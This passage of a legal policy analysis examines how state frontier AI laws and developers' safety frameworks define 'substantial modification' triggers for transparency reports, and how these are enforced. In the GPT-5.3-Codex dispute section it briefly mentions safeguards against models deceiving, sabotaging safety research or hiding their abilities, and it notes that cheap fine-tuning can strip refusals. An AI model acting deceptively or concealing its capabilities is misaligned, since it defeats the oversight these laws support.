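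If the score rises by eight points, the lab publishes one report on its website. A system card works in both states if it includes everything they require, and neither act requires the lab to send the state a copy. If the score rises by two points, the lab can release the version without a report, though officials in either state could still argue that the change was substantial under the statute, regardless of the framework. A cautious lab would therefore record why it decided against a report, taking both states' laws into account.

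Updating a model does not by itself require a new filing with New York's oversight office. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement there and renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the filed information changes materially. The statement covers information such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a lab could replace its entire model without changing any of it.

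If the lab's own staff use the new version before release, the lab must send both states any summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. If a critical safety incident poses no imminent danger, the lab has 72 hours to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California.

A smaller frontier developer would publish the same basic report in both states if it judged the update substantial.

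The trigger will be especially important in New York's first year. The duty to report arises when a developer deploys a model, so a model already on the market on January 1, 2027 does not appear to need a report under the RAISE Act until its first substantial modification. The public may already have a report on the original version because of SB 53, but only if the developer deployed that version after California's law took effect.

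### Illinois adopts the phrase too

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 into law in July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, gives the date as July 6, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives it as July 7.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies both phrases about substantial modification. Every frontier developer must publish a report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and a large developer's framework must describe how it decides when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The act doesn't define either phrase. Its framework requirement uses California's looser wording, "approaches", instead of New York's "in detail".

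The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets no later date for transparency reports, but its framework requirement begins on January 1, 2028. During 2027, Illinois apparently requires large developers to report substantial modifications without requiring them to explain how they identify these changes. This gap should have little practical effect, because most of these developers will already have had to explain this in California.

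Two smaller differences in the Illinois act could affect particular updates. Its definition of deployment excludes access for "researching" a model, as well as access for developing or evaluating it. A lab that gives university researchers a modified version to study how it works would therefore have a clearer exemption in Illinois. The act also does not define "artificial intelligence model". California and New York define one as a kind of "system", which supports the argument that removing a separate filter modifies the model. That argument is harder to make in Illinois.

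Illinois also requires large developers to put their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The format could help outsiders compare successive versions of a model, but only when the developer decides a version needs a report.

The most important addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must assess whether a large developer has substantially complied with the section that contains both the framework and the reporting duty. An auditor would presumably ask for a list of the year's updates and check why some had no report. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit might expose a developer that ignored its own criterion, but it is less likely to expose one whose criterion is weak, because without a statutory definition the auditor will probably test the developer's decisions against the developer's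 own framework.

### Three states and no definition

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard. This is largely true for documents, since a lab can use one framework and one system card in every state. The shared phrase also prevents an update from counting as a modification in New York but not in California because the legislatures set different numerical thresholds.

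Copying the phrase makes the rules consistent between states, but companies can still apply them differently. If one lab reports every new round of training and another reports only new version numbers, they will keep doing so in all three states. A reader who sees six reports from the first lab and one from the second can't tell which lab changed its models more.

The states may come to interpret the same words differently. A court can consider another state's interpretation but does not have to follow it, and each state's courts have different sources to draw on. A California judge could borrow the definition of substantial modification from California's law on training data, which has no authority in New York. Illinois's auditors may develop their own working rules.

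New York's oversight office is best placed to define "substantial modification" first, because it can write a rule without waiting for a lawsuit or a new statute. Labs would probably apply a clear New York definition everywhere to avoid keeping a separate list of substantial modifications for each state. California and Illinois could still read the phrase more broadly, and a lab that followed New York's rule would then have failed to write reports that those states require.

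## How frontier developers have stated their own criteria

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model is "substantially modified". Google has published something close to a test, and Meta lists the kinds of release that need a report. Microsoft uses a number to decide when to assess a model, but not when to publish anything. OpenAI and xAI list events that may lead them to re-examine a model, but don't specify which updates need a new transparency report. Anthropic's public summaries of its framework contain no criterion.

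A developer that states no criterion is not necessarily violating the law, because only large frontier developers need one, and outsiders can rarely tell which companies qualify. Some of these documents are also meant to satisfy EU law or voluntary commitments, which explains much of their wording.

### Google's two-part test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could contribute to serious harm if Google added no safeguards, for instance by helping people with modest resources carry out a biological attack. Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. On the most natural reading, a later version is a "substantial modification" that needs another full assessment if two conditions hold:

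- The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- Google believes that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

Google's example is a version that reaches one of the critical levels when the previous version had not.

Google applies the test by checking versions of a model after each round of post-training, the training that follows the original training run. It considers the version's origins, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the critical levels.

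Google compares each version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so it counts small gains across updates together. SB 53 does not specify which baseline to use. Google also treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, regardless of product name.

The test covers only increases in capability, so switching off a safety filter would not meet the first condition, even if it raised the risk. Google might still revise its risk assessment after monitoring or an incident, but the framework doesn't make that a substantial modification.

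The second condition depends on what Google believes. An official who thought Google had misjudged an update would have to argue about what the company believed as well as what the model could do. Officials could more easily enforce a test based on what a reasonable developer would believe.

It is also unclear whether the test determines when Google publishes a transparency report. The framework connects a substantial modification to a new assessment, but not to a report, and it doesn't name SB 53 as its basis. Google probably uses the same test for both assessments and reports, because its wording is close to the statute's. However, the framework and SB 53 don't cover quite the same models. Google defines frontier models by comparison with its other models, so an older model could exceed California's computing threshold but no longer be a frontier model under Google's definition.

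Google leaves important decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. A member of the research organization GovAI, writing in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions but called the governance section thin. The section doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree.

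### Meta's list of releases that need a report

Meta's rules are about publication, so they come closer to answering the question SB 53 poses. The company announced its current framework on April 8, 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it publishes a "preparedness report" on a model's risks, test results and safeguards. Its list includes these releases:

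- A new model that Meta has trained from scratch.
- A significant update to a released model, if Meta used substantially more computing power than for the last version with a published report, or if the model has crossed one of its risk thresholds.
- A released model with significant changes that materially increase its capabilities in the areas of catastrophic risk that Meta tracks.

Meta's examples of significant changes include new tools, software that lets a model act as an agent, and new types of input or output. Meta might therefore need a report if it gave an existing model a tool for biological analysis, even if the model's weights had not changed. SB 53 leaves unclear whether such a change requires a report.

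The computing rule also covers updates that have little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, months of heavy training to improve a model's fiction writing might require a report under this rule but would probably not meet Google's second condition.

Meta measures the increase from the last version it reported on. Suppose that version took 2 × 10^26 operations and Meta then makes five updates of 10^25 operations each. Each update adds 5 percent, but Meta counts the combined 25 percent. It doesn't specify whether 25 percent is "substantial", nor does it define a "significant" change. Modifications it considers non-material keep the risk rating of the underlying model and need no new report.

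Meta has a separate rule for trials of new versions with a limited percentage of users. If a version is reasonably likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones, Meta makes a preliminary assessment before the trial and includes the findings in the report it publishes with the wider release. Waiting until then to publish complies with SB 53 only if the trial isn't a deployment, which is doubtful when the users are ordinary customers.

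Meta also promises to update a report if it moves a model from closed access to an open release, in which anyone can download the weights. California's SB 53 probably doesn't require this, because the model itself is unchanged.

Meta also puts its Director of Alignment and Risk in charge of preparedness reports, under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer, so an outsider would at least know whose judgment to question. The commitment is weakest on timing, because Meta promises reports "in a timely manner", while California requires them by the time of deployment.

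### Microsoft's one-third rule

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) contains the only numerical test for modifications in these documents. Microsoft considers a model "substantially" fine-tuned if the fine-tuning took more than one-third of the computing power used for the base model. It applies this test to its own models and to other companies' models that it adapts. If it doesn't know how much computing power went into another company's model, it sets the threshold at one-third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

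The threshold is high for the largest models. If a base model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, then to meet the threshold Microsoft would have to fine-tune it with more than 10^26, which is California's threshold for an entire frontier model. If Microsoft didn't know the base model's total, fine-tuning would meet the threshold at one-thirtieth of 10^26.

Microsoft doesn't specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning count together. In the earlier SB 53 example, the developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for its original training run and 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8 × 10^25 for three updates. No single update reaches one-third of the original run's operations, but the first two together do.

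Microsoft gives any model that passes the threshold a "leading indicator assessment", a set of general benchmarks that shows whether the model needs closer testing for dangerous capabilities. It also runs this assessment on any model covered by California's or New York's law. It repeats the assessment at least every six months to account for further training and new tools, including some changes that the one-third rule misses.

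Microsoft uses a looser criterion for closer testing, which it repeats after "material changes" to a deployed model's risk profile, such as fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability or a decision to let customers fine-tune the model. This criterion is probably a better guide to risk than the one-third rule, since removing a model's refusals can take very little computing power.

Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities, evaluations and risk rating, but it doesn't specify which updates require it to publish new information. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on releasing a model that has gone through closer testing, but the company's framework doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a modification is substantial.

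### Events that may prompt another look at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The company describes it as both its frontier AI framework under California law and its public summary for the EU's code of practice, a set of commitments that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. The framework never uses the phrase "substantially modified".

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a substantial modification criterion is its rule for updating "model reports", which it equates with California's transparency reports. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

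This would be a fairly good criterion because it covers more than capability and outsiders can argue over the evidence for "reasonable grounds". But OpenAI limits the rule to models subject to the EU AI Act. Many models will be sold in both the EU and California, so an update that triggers the rule may well lead to a new report that Californians can also use. The framework has no corresponding rule for versions that OpenAI releases first, or only, in the United States.

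OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It makes no update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI doesn't repeat the limit to EU models here, so this review might apply more widely, although one of the exceptions cites the EU code.

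SB 53 doesn't include those exceptions. A substantially modified version needs a report even if it will be on the market for only three weeks or is safer than the last one. A twice-yearly review could also come months after the deployment that made a report due.

OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations to check whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. It may do so when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk profile has materially changed. OpenAI doesn't commit to running these evaluations or specify a result that would require a report. Models covered by the framework go through tests before deployment, and OpenAI describes three tiers of dangerous capability for cyberattacks and for weapons. The framework doesn't tie substantial modification to a move to a higher tier, though OpenAI could have done so.

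The framework doesn't assign the decision to anyone either. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about risk, and the company's lawyers oversee changes to the framework.

xAI has published two relevant versions of its framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, declares that it complies with SB 53, yet it contains no criterion for substantial modifications. xAI says that it may share benchmark results "upon new major releases" and that it will adapt the framework before launching "major new capabilities". It doesn't define "major" in either place, and neither statement is about when to publish a transparency report.

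Under the December document, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model could change a lot without reaching these release limits. For example, an update could quadruple the share of restricted questions a model answers, from 1 percent to 4 percent, and the model would still meet the first limit.

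xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, gives neither number and doesn't mention California's law. It refers to the EU code instead. Like OpenAI, xAI says that it "may" run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points to determine whether it needs more safeguards or an updated evaluation report:

- xAI releases an updated model.
- A serious incident occurs.
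- New uses of the model, or integrations into xAI's systems, materially increase risk.
- xAI has reason to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed.

These are sensible occasions for testing, and the list is broad enough to cover disabling a filter or adding a tool. But the evaluations are optional, and xAI promises to document the results of its risk assessments but not to publish them. Its only firm commitment on timing is to fully assess its frontier models at least once a year.

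The two companies' wording is similar, probably because both drew on the EU code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also draws mainly on that code. The code has rules for keeping an existing report up to date, but a company that starts from it would have to add California's criterion itself.

xAI may not have needed one in December. LawAI's count in January 2026 included it among frontier developers but not among large ones. That would excuse the omission in law, though a reader who relied on xAI's statement of compliance would still not learn how it identifies a substantial modification.

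### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with the California law. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers by capability. The announcement doesn't describe how Anthropic identifies a substantially modified model.

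According to a slightly more informative July 2026 summary of its safety practices, Anthropic publishes a system card, or an addendum to one, "with each new model family release". Outsiders could apply a rule based on model families fairly easily, because they can see when a company announces a new one. But such a rule might miss a large change within a family, and Anthropic describes this as its practice, not as its criterion under SB 53. Neither the announcement nor the summary reproduces the framework's provisions on modified models, so they don't show how precise the framework's criterion is.

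Anthropic has also proposed a similar trigger for federal law. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* calls for developers to update a system card if they have "substantially revised" the model. The December announcement makes the same proposal but uses the term "substantially modified", which it leaves undefined, as California did.

### The criteria side by side

| Framework | Wording for changed models | Test, and what it determines | Who decides | Could an outsider apply it? |
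|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Substantial modification" | A capability increase that Google believes could undermine its acceptance of the risks; determines whether to repeat the full assessment | An unnamed "governance function" | In part: new abilities may be visible, but Google's view of the risk is not |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Significant update" and "significant changes" | More computing power, a crossed risk threshold, or materially greater dangerous capabilities; determines whether to publish a report | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | In part: new tools are visible, but computing power usually is not |
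| Microsoft, February 2026 | "Substantially fine-tunes" | Fine-tuning that takes over one-third of the base model's computing power; determines whether to run an initial assessment | Nobody named for this decision | Only with figures for computing power |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | No use of the statutory phrase | For EU models, a materially undermined basis for accepting risk; elsewhere, optional evaluations after an update | Nobody named for this decision | No, outside the EU rule |
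| xAI, December 2025 | "New major releases" | None | Nobody named for this decision | No |
| xAI, June 2026 | "Updated model" | Four events that may prompt a smaller evaluation | Nobody named for this decision | No: the events are partly visible, but none requires a report |
| Anthropic, July 2026 summary | "New model family release" | A new family gets a system card or addendum; the summary gives no test for modifications | Not given in the summary | Only for new families |

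### How much room developers need

The best argument for general criteria is that testing methods change quickly. Microsoft adds a benchmark to its initial assessment only if the best models typically score below 70 percent on it, because a test that every model passes shows little. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and xAI dropped its two numerical limits after six months.

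A numerical threshold can also exclude important changes. Microsoft's one-third rule, for example, would not cover a small amount of fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals. Anthropic argues more broadly that legislation should make safety practices visible to the public without prescribing technical approaches that may later stop making sense.

This is a good reason to keep test scores out of statutes, and perhaps out of frameworks too. But it isn't a reason for a framework to omit the version a developer uses for comparison, the kinds of change that count, or the person who decides, since none of those depends on the latest benchmark. Google already names its baseline, and Meta lists kinds of change and identifies the responsible official.

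A developer could combine these elements in a few sentences, promising a new report whenever a version, compared with the last one it reported on, reaches a higher risk tier, gains a tool that materially increases its dangerous capabilities, or loses a major safeguard. A named official would make the decision and record the reasons. The developer could still replace its tests every month, and outsiders who noticed a powerful new tool without a report could ask why there wasn't one.

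Anthropic supports SB 53 partly because companies can no longer quietly abandon safety practices that used to be voluntary. That argument also depends on criteria like these, because people can notice that a company has abandoned a practice only if the company described it clearly enough. If OpenAI reported on every modest update this year and on half of them next year, it would be hard to show that the change violated its framework.

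None of this shows that OpenAI or xAI withholds reports, and either company might publish more than the law requires. But when an update arrives without a report, a reader can't tell whether the company judged the change minor or never considered the question. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists and employees need a stated criterion to compare an update with.

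The critical reading is stronger for OpenAI and xAI, because their documents leave the decision almost entirely to discretion. Google and Meta also use words open to interpretation, such as "material" and "significant", but they give outsiders something to dispute. The difference will matter more from January 1, 2027, when New York starts requiring large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle this decision. Saying that evaluations after an update are optional would do little to meet that requirement.

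## Who can enforce these triggers, and what makes enforcement uncertain

In Colorado, California and New York, a developer that ignores its own criterion, or never writes one, faces a penalty only if the state attorney general takes it to court. Customers, competitors and advocacy groups can complain to the attorney general, but these laws don't let them sue over a missing report or notice.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Cure period or defense | Private suits |
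|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 law | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 60 days to cure, until 2030, unless the violation was knowing or repeated | None under this law; discrimination suits continue under older laws |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | No cure period; a good-faith exception covers statements only | Only by whistleblowers, over their own protections |
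| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers | No cure period | None |

Colorado's 2024 act also gave enforcement to the attorney general alone. Unlike the 2026 law, it offered a defense to companies that found and fixed their own violations while following a recognized risk management framework.

### Colorado's penalties and the time to avoid them

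Under Colorado's 2026 law, failing to send a required update notice is a deceptive trade practice. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Suppose a vendor adds graduation years to its applicant ranker without telling the 150 employers that use it. The law requires notice to "each deployer", so the attorney general could argue that the vendor committed 150 violations and owes up to $3 million.

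The vendor would probably pay no penalty the first time. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, he must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. A vendor can presumably cure a missed notice by sending it late, even if employers have already used the changed ranker to screen applicants for months.

The attorney general can skip the cure period if the violation was knowing or repeated. A vendor that misses three monthly notices in a row has arguably violated the law repeatedly, even if it thought each update was minor. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to limit "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected violations.

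The cure provision expires on January 1, 2030. The same subsection requires the attorney general to report every January, starting in 2028, how many cases he has filed and how many cure periods he has offered. The reporting requirement expires on the same date, so the public can count on only two reports.

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing staff can help, but the state is unlikely to check many changelogs on its own initiative.

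Private discrimination suits may give vendors a stronger reason to send notices. Rejected applicants can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The 2026 law generally voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other. A vendor can still rely on such a term if it met its documentation and notice duties and the employer used the product in a way the vendor never intended. A vendor that skipped an update notice could therefore lose contractual protection worth far more than $20,000.

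### The penalty gap for smaller frontier developers

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report, but its penalty applies only to large ones. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes "a large frontier developer" for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework.

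A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue that skips a required report breaks the law, but the penalty section doesn't apply to it. The attorney general might sue under California's general law against unfair competition, which covers unlawful business practices. The company could reply that the legislature deliberately limited penalties to large developers, and it is hard to predict which argument would win. Until a court decides, compliance depends mostly on the company's concern for its reputation and on pressure from customers or investors.

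A large developer that skips a report could face more than one penalty. If its framework required a report on the update, the omission might count as two violations, one for failing to publish a document and one for failing to follow the framework. The statute doesn't specify whether each further day without a report is another violation.

Even the maximum penalty of $1 million is small for these companies. It is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's revenue, which must exceed $500 million. The amount must also depend on the severity of the violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also exempted false or misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption doesn't cover missing reports, though a court would probably impose a lower penalty on a developer that made an honest mistake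 about whether an update was substantial.

New York's higher maximum penalty for later violations matters most for a lab that keeps releasing updates without reports. If a lab skips the same report in both states, each state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

### What an outsider would have to prove

No one can argue about whether a change was substantial until someone notices it. After an unannounced update, users may get different answers but can't tell whether the lab retrained the model, edited its system prompt, loosened a filter or let the model spend longer on each answer.

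Outside testing can help, but small changes are hard to distinguish from chance. If a research group asks the chatbot 200 new cybersecurity questions every month and it usually answers half correctly, the standard error of the difference between two months is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or 5 percentage points. Chance alone could therefore produce a difference of nearly 10 points. If the lab's framework requires a report after a five-point rise, the group would need at least 770 questions a month to distinguish that rise from chance. Repeating the same questions would reduce the noise, but the lab might have trained its model on them by then.

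Dangerous abilities are even harder to test. A model with good safeguards refuses to answer questions about growing pathogens, so an outsider may not discover that the latest update made it much better at answering them.

An attorney general would next have to show that the change was substantial. The lab will argue that its published criterion determines what counts as substantial, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the statutory phrase has a meaning independent of that criterion. Even a claim that the lab violated its own criterion can depend on facts that only the company has, such as what Google believed about an update's risks.

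An attorney general can demand internal records, but needs a reason to start an investigation. Employees are most likely to provide one, because they know which versions the lab shipped and what its tests found. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations. Those employees can sue to enforce the protections, but can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Late amendments removed contractors from these protections, according to the California Assembly's analysis, so a contract tester who reports an undisclosed jump in a model's hacking ability takes a bigger risk than a protected employee would.

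Colorado's record-keeping rules make changes somewhat easier to trace. An applicant rejected by the same employer in March and again in June can ask for the ranker's version number each time. If it changes from 4.1 to 4.2, the applicant knows the product changed, and the vendor's changelog should show the attorney general how. But employers who never received notice of an update are unlikely to complain, because they may not know it happened.

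### Who could settle what the terms mean

Colorado's attorney general is already writing rules, but he doesn't have to define modifications or material updates. The statute requires him to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on what deployers must tell people after an adverse decision and on those people's rights to correction and human review. Rules on the rest of the law, including the notices these changes require, are optional.

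The Colorado Department of Law used little of that optional power in its August draft, which defines neither kind of change. The draft's section on developers covers how to describe a product's uses, training data and limitations, and when a developer may withhold trade secrets. It doesn't explain what an update notice should contain or how long "a reasonable time" is.

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23 and hold a hearing on October 26. The revised draft came out on October 6. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that on the day of the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups asked the attorney general to reconsider the rules, partly because companies had so little time to implement them.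 Crenshaw wrote that day that the final rules would not appear until shortly before the law takes effect.

A proposed Colorado rule could indirectly affect update notices by clarifying when a product materially influences a consequential decision and so counts as a covered ADMT. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two interpretations of "materially influence". The October draft adopted the second, under which an output counts only if it is a substantial factor in the decision. The draft also presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it.

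Crenshaw objected that a trained reviewer might independently reach the same conclusion as the software. The objection is fair, because agreement alone doesn't show influence. But employers usually have better evidence than applicants of how they made a decision, and they can rebut the presumption by showing that they independently reviewed substantial other information. If the presumption survives, probably more products will count as covered and more vendors will owe notices when they update their products.

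The attorney general also promised, in a cover letter with the October draft, to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw complained that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define those violations. If the attorney general keeps it, his first cases are unlikely to clarify what counts as a material update, because a vendor that honestly misjudged a borderline change would not be a priority.

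New York's oversight office, in the Department of Financial Services, could use its rulemaking power to define "substantially modified version", but the RAISE Act neither requires this nor sets a deadline. The office would normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments first, so even if it started immediately, labs would have to decide for themselves whether updates in early 2027 count as substantial modifications.

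California's annual review of definitions is the least likely of these routes to help. The recommendations due by January 1, 2027 don't have to address modifications, and only the legislature can act on them.

A court could interpret the phrase in an enforcement case, but this would probably take years. The attorney general would have to find a suitable update and sue, and a large lab might well settle to avoid a public trial over its internal tests. A settlement would bind only that lab. Even if the case reached judgment, a trial judge's interpretation would not bind other judges, so a binding statewide interpretation would require an appeal.

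### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 gives some idea of how an argument over a modified model might go. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's benchmark results also showed it coding much better than earlier models.

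The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

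OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests.

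The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can choose and change their own safety plans as long as they follow them and are honest about them.

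As of February 10, 2026, the attorney general's office had told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

This dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework, not whether GPT-5.3-Codex was a substantially modified version of an earlier model, and OpenAI had published a system card for it anyway. A watchdog would probably find it harder to start a dispute over an unreported modification. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its public risk rating and safety report, but a lab that considers an update minor may publish nothing about it.

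A lab that skipped a report could also make OpenAI's point about ambiguous wording. If its framework promises reports on "significant" updates, the lab can say it never meant to include the update in question. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and there is a good argument for treating frameworks the same way, because developers choose the wording and benefit from its gaps. But a framework is not a contract with the public, and a judge may hesitate to penalize a lab for breaking an unclear promise.

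The timing of OpenAI's explanation also matters. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify material modifications to its framework. A critic could say that an explanation that narrows a safeguard is such a modification, while the developer would say that it only explains what the framework always meant. A lab could similarly clarify its criterion for substantial modifications on the day it ships an update that might otherwise have met it.

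The disagreement over proxy tests would probably recur too. If a criterion depends on a rise in dangerous capabilities and the tests are inconclusive, the developer decides how to treat the uncertain results. The attorney general would then have to prove that the capability rose, using much the same tests.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Colorado's attorney general currently cannot enforce the 2026 law because of a lawsuit over the 2024 act it replaced. xAI sued him in federal court on April 9, 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* describes AI systems as instruments of free expression. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI mainly argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the 2024 act would have forced the company to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state's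 views.

xAI also relied on the constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection, and on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade with other states. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) reported that the U.S. Justice Department intervened two weeks later. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department argued that the act unconstitutionally required AI systems to "incorporate discriminatory ideology".

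The parties then agreed to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), xAI must request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The attorney general may not investigate or take enforcement action against violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement from the same legislative session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

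The protected period could cover the law's first few months. If the attorney general adopts final rules on December 30, 2026, xAI has until January 27 to file its request. If the court rules on May 3, the protection covers violations through May 17. A vendor that fails to tell employers about a February update would apparently avoid a penalty for that failure, even if xAI lost. The attorney general might argue that a vendor still withholding the notice in June is committing a new violation, but the order doesn't address this.

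The order bars enforcement of Colorado's AI act against anyone, although the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also treats the bar as general, reporting that the law would not be enforced until the court ruled. The order doesn't postpone the law's start date or block private suits under older discrimination laws. Companies will still owe update notices from January 1, 2027, a date that Zweifel-Keegan repeated in late November.

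The case was still pending on October 8, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). EPIC noted in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement law removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which could leave the court with little or nothing to decide. The law firm McDermott, however, expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

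Both could be right, because the court's order lets xAI amend its complaint if necessary. But the new law would be harder to attack on the old grounds, because it drops the requirement that companies take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. That requirement was central to the argument that the state was dictating the content of models' output. xAI could still object that notices are compelled speech. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a commercial product more readily than rules about opinions, so the duty to tell an employer about an update is probably one of the easier parts of the law to defend.

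xAI lost an early round in another state. A federal court in Minnesota denied it a preliminary injunction against a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The court relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, and xAI appealed. The point about delay should matter less in Colorado, where xAI is following a schedule that the court approved.

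### Federal preemption

Congress can pass a law that preempts state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order but can direct federal agencies to challenge it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's account of the Colorado case. The firm added that attempts to preempt state laws through Congress had so far failed.

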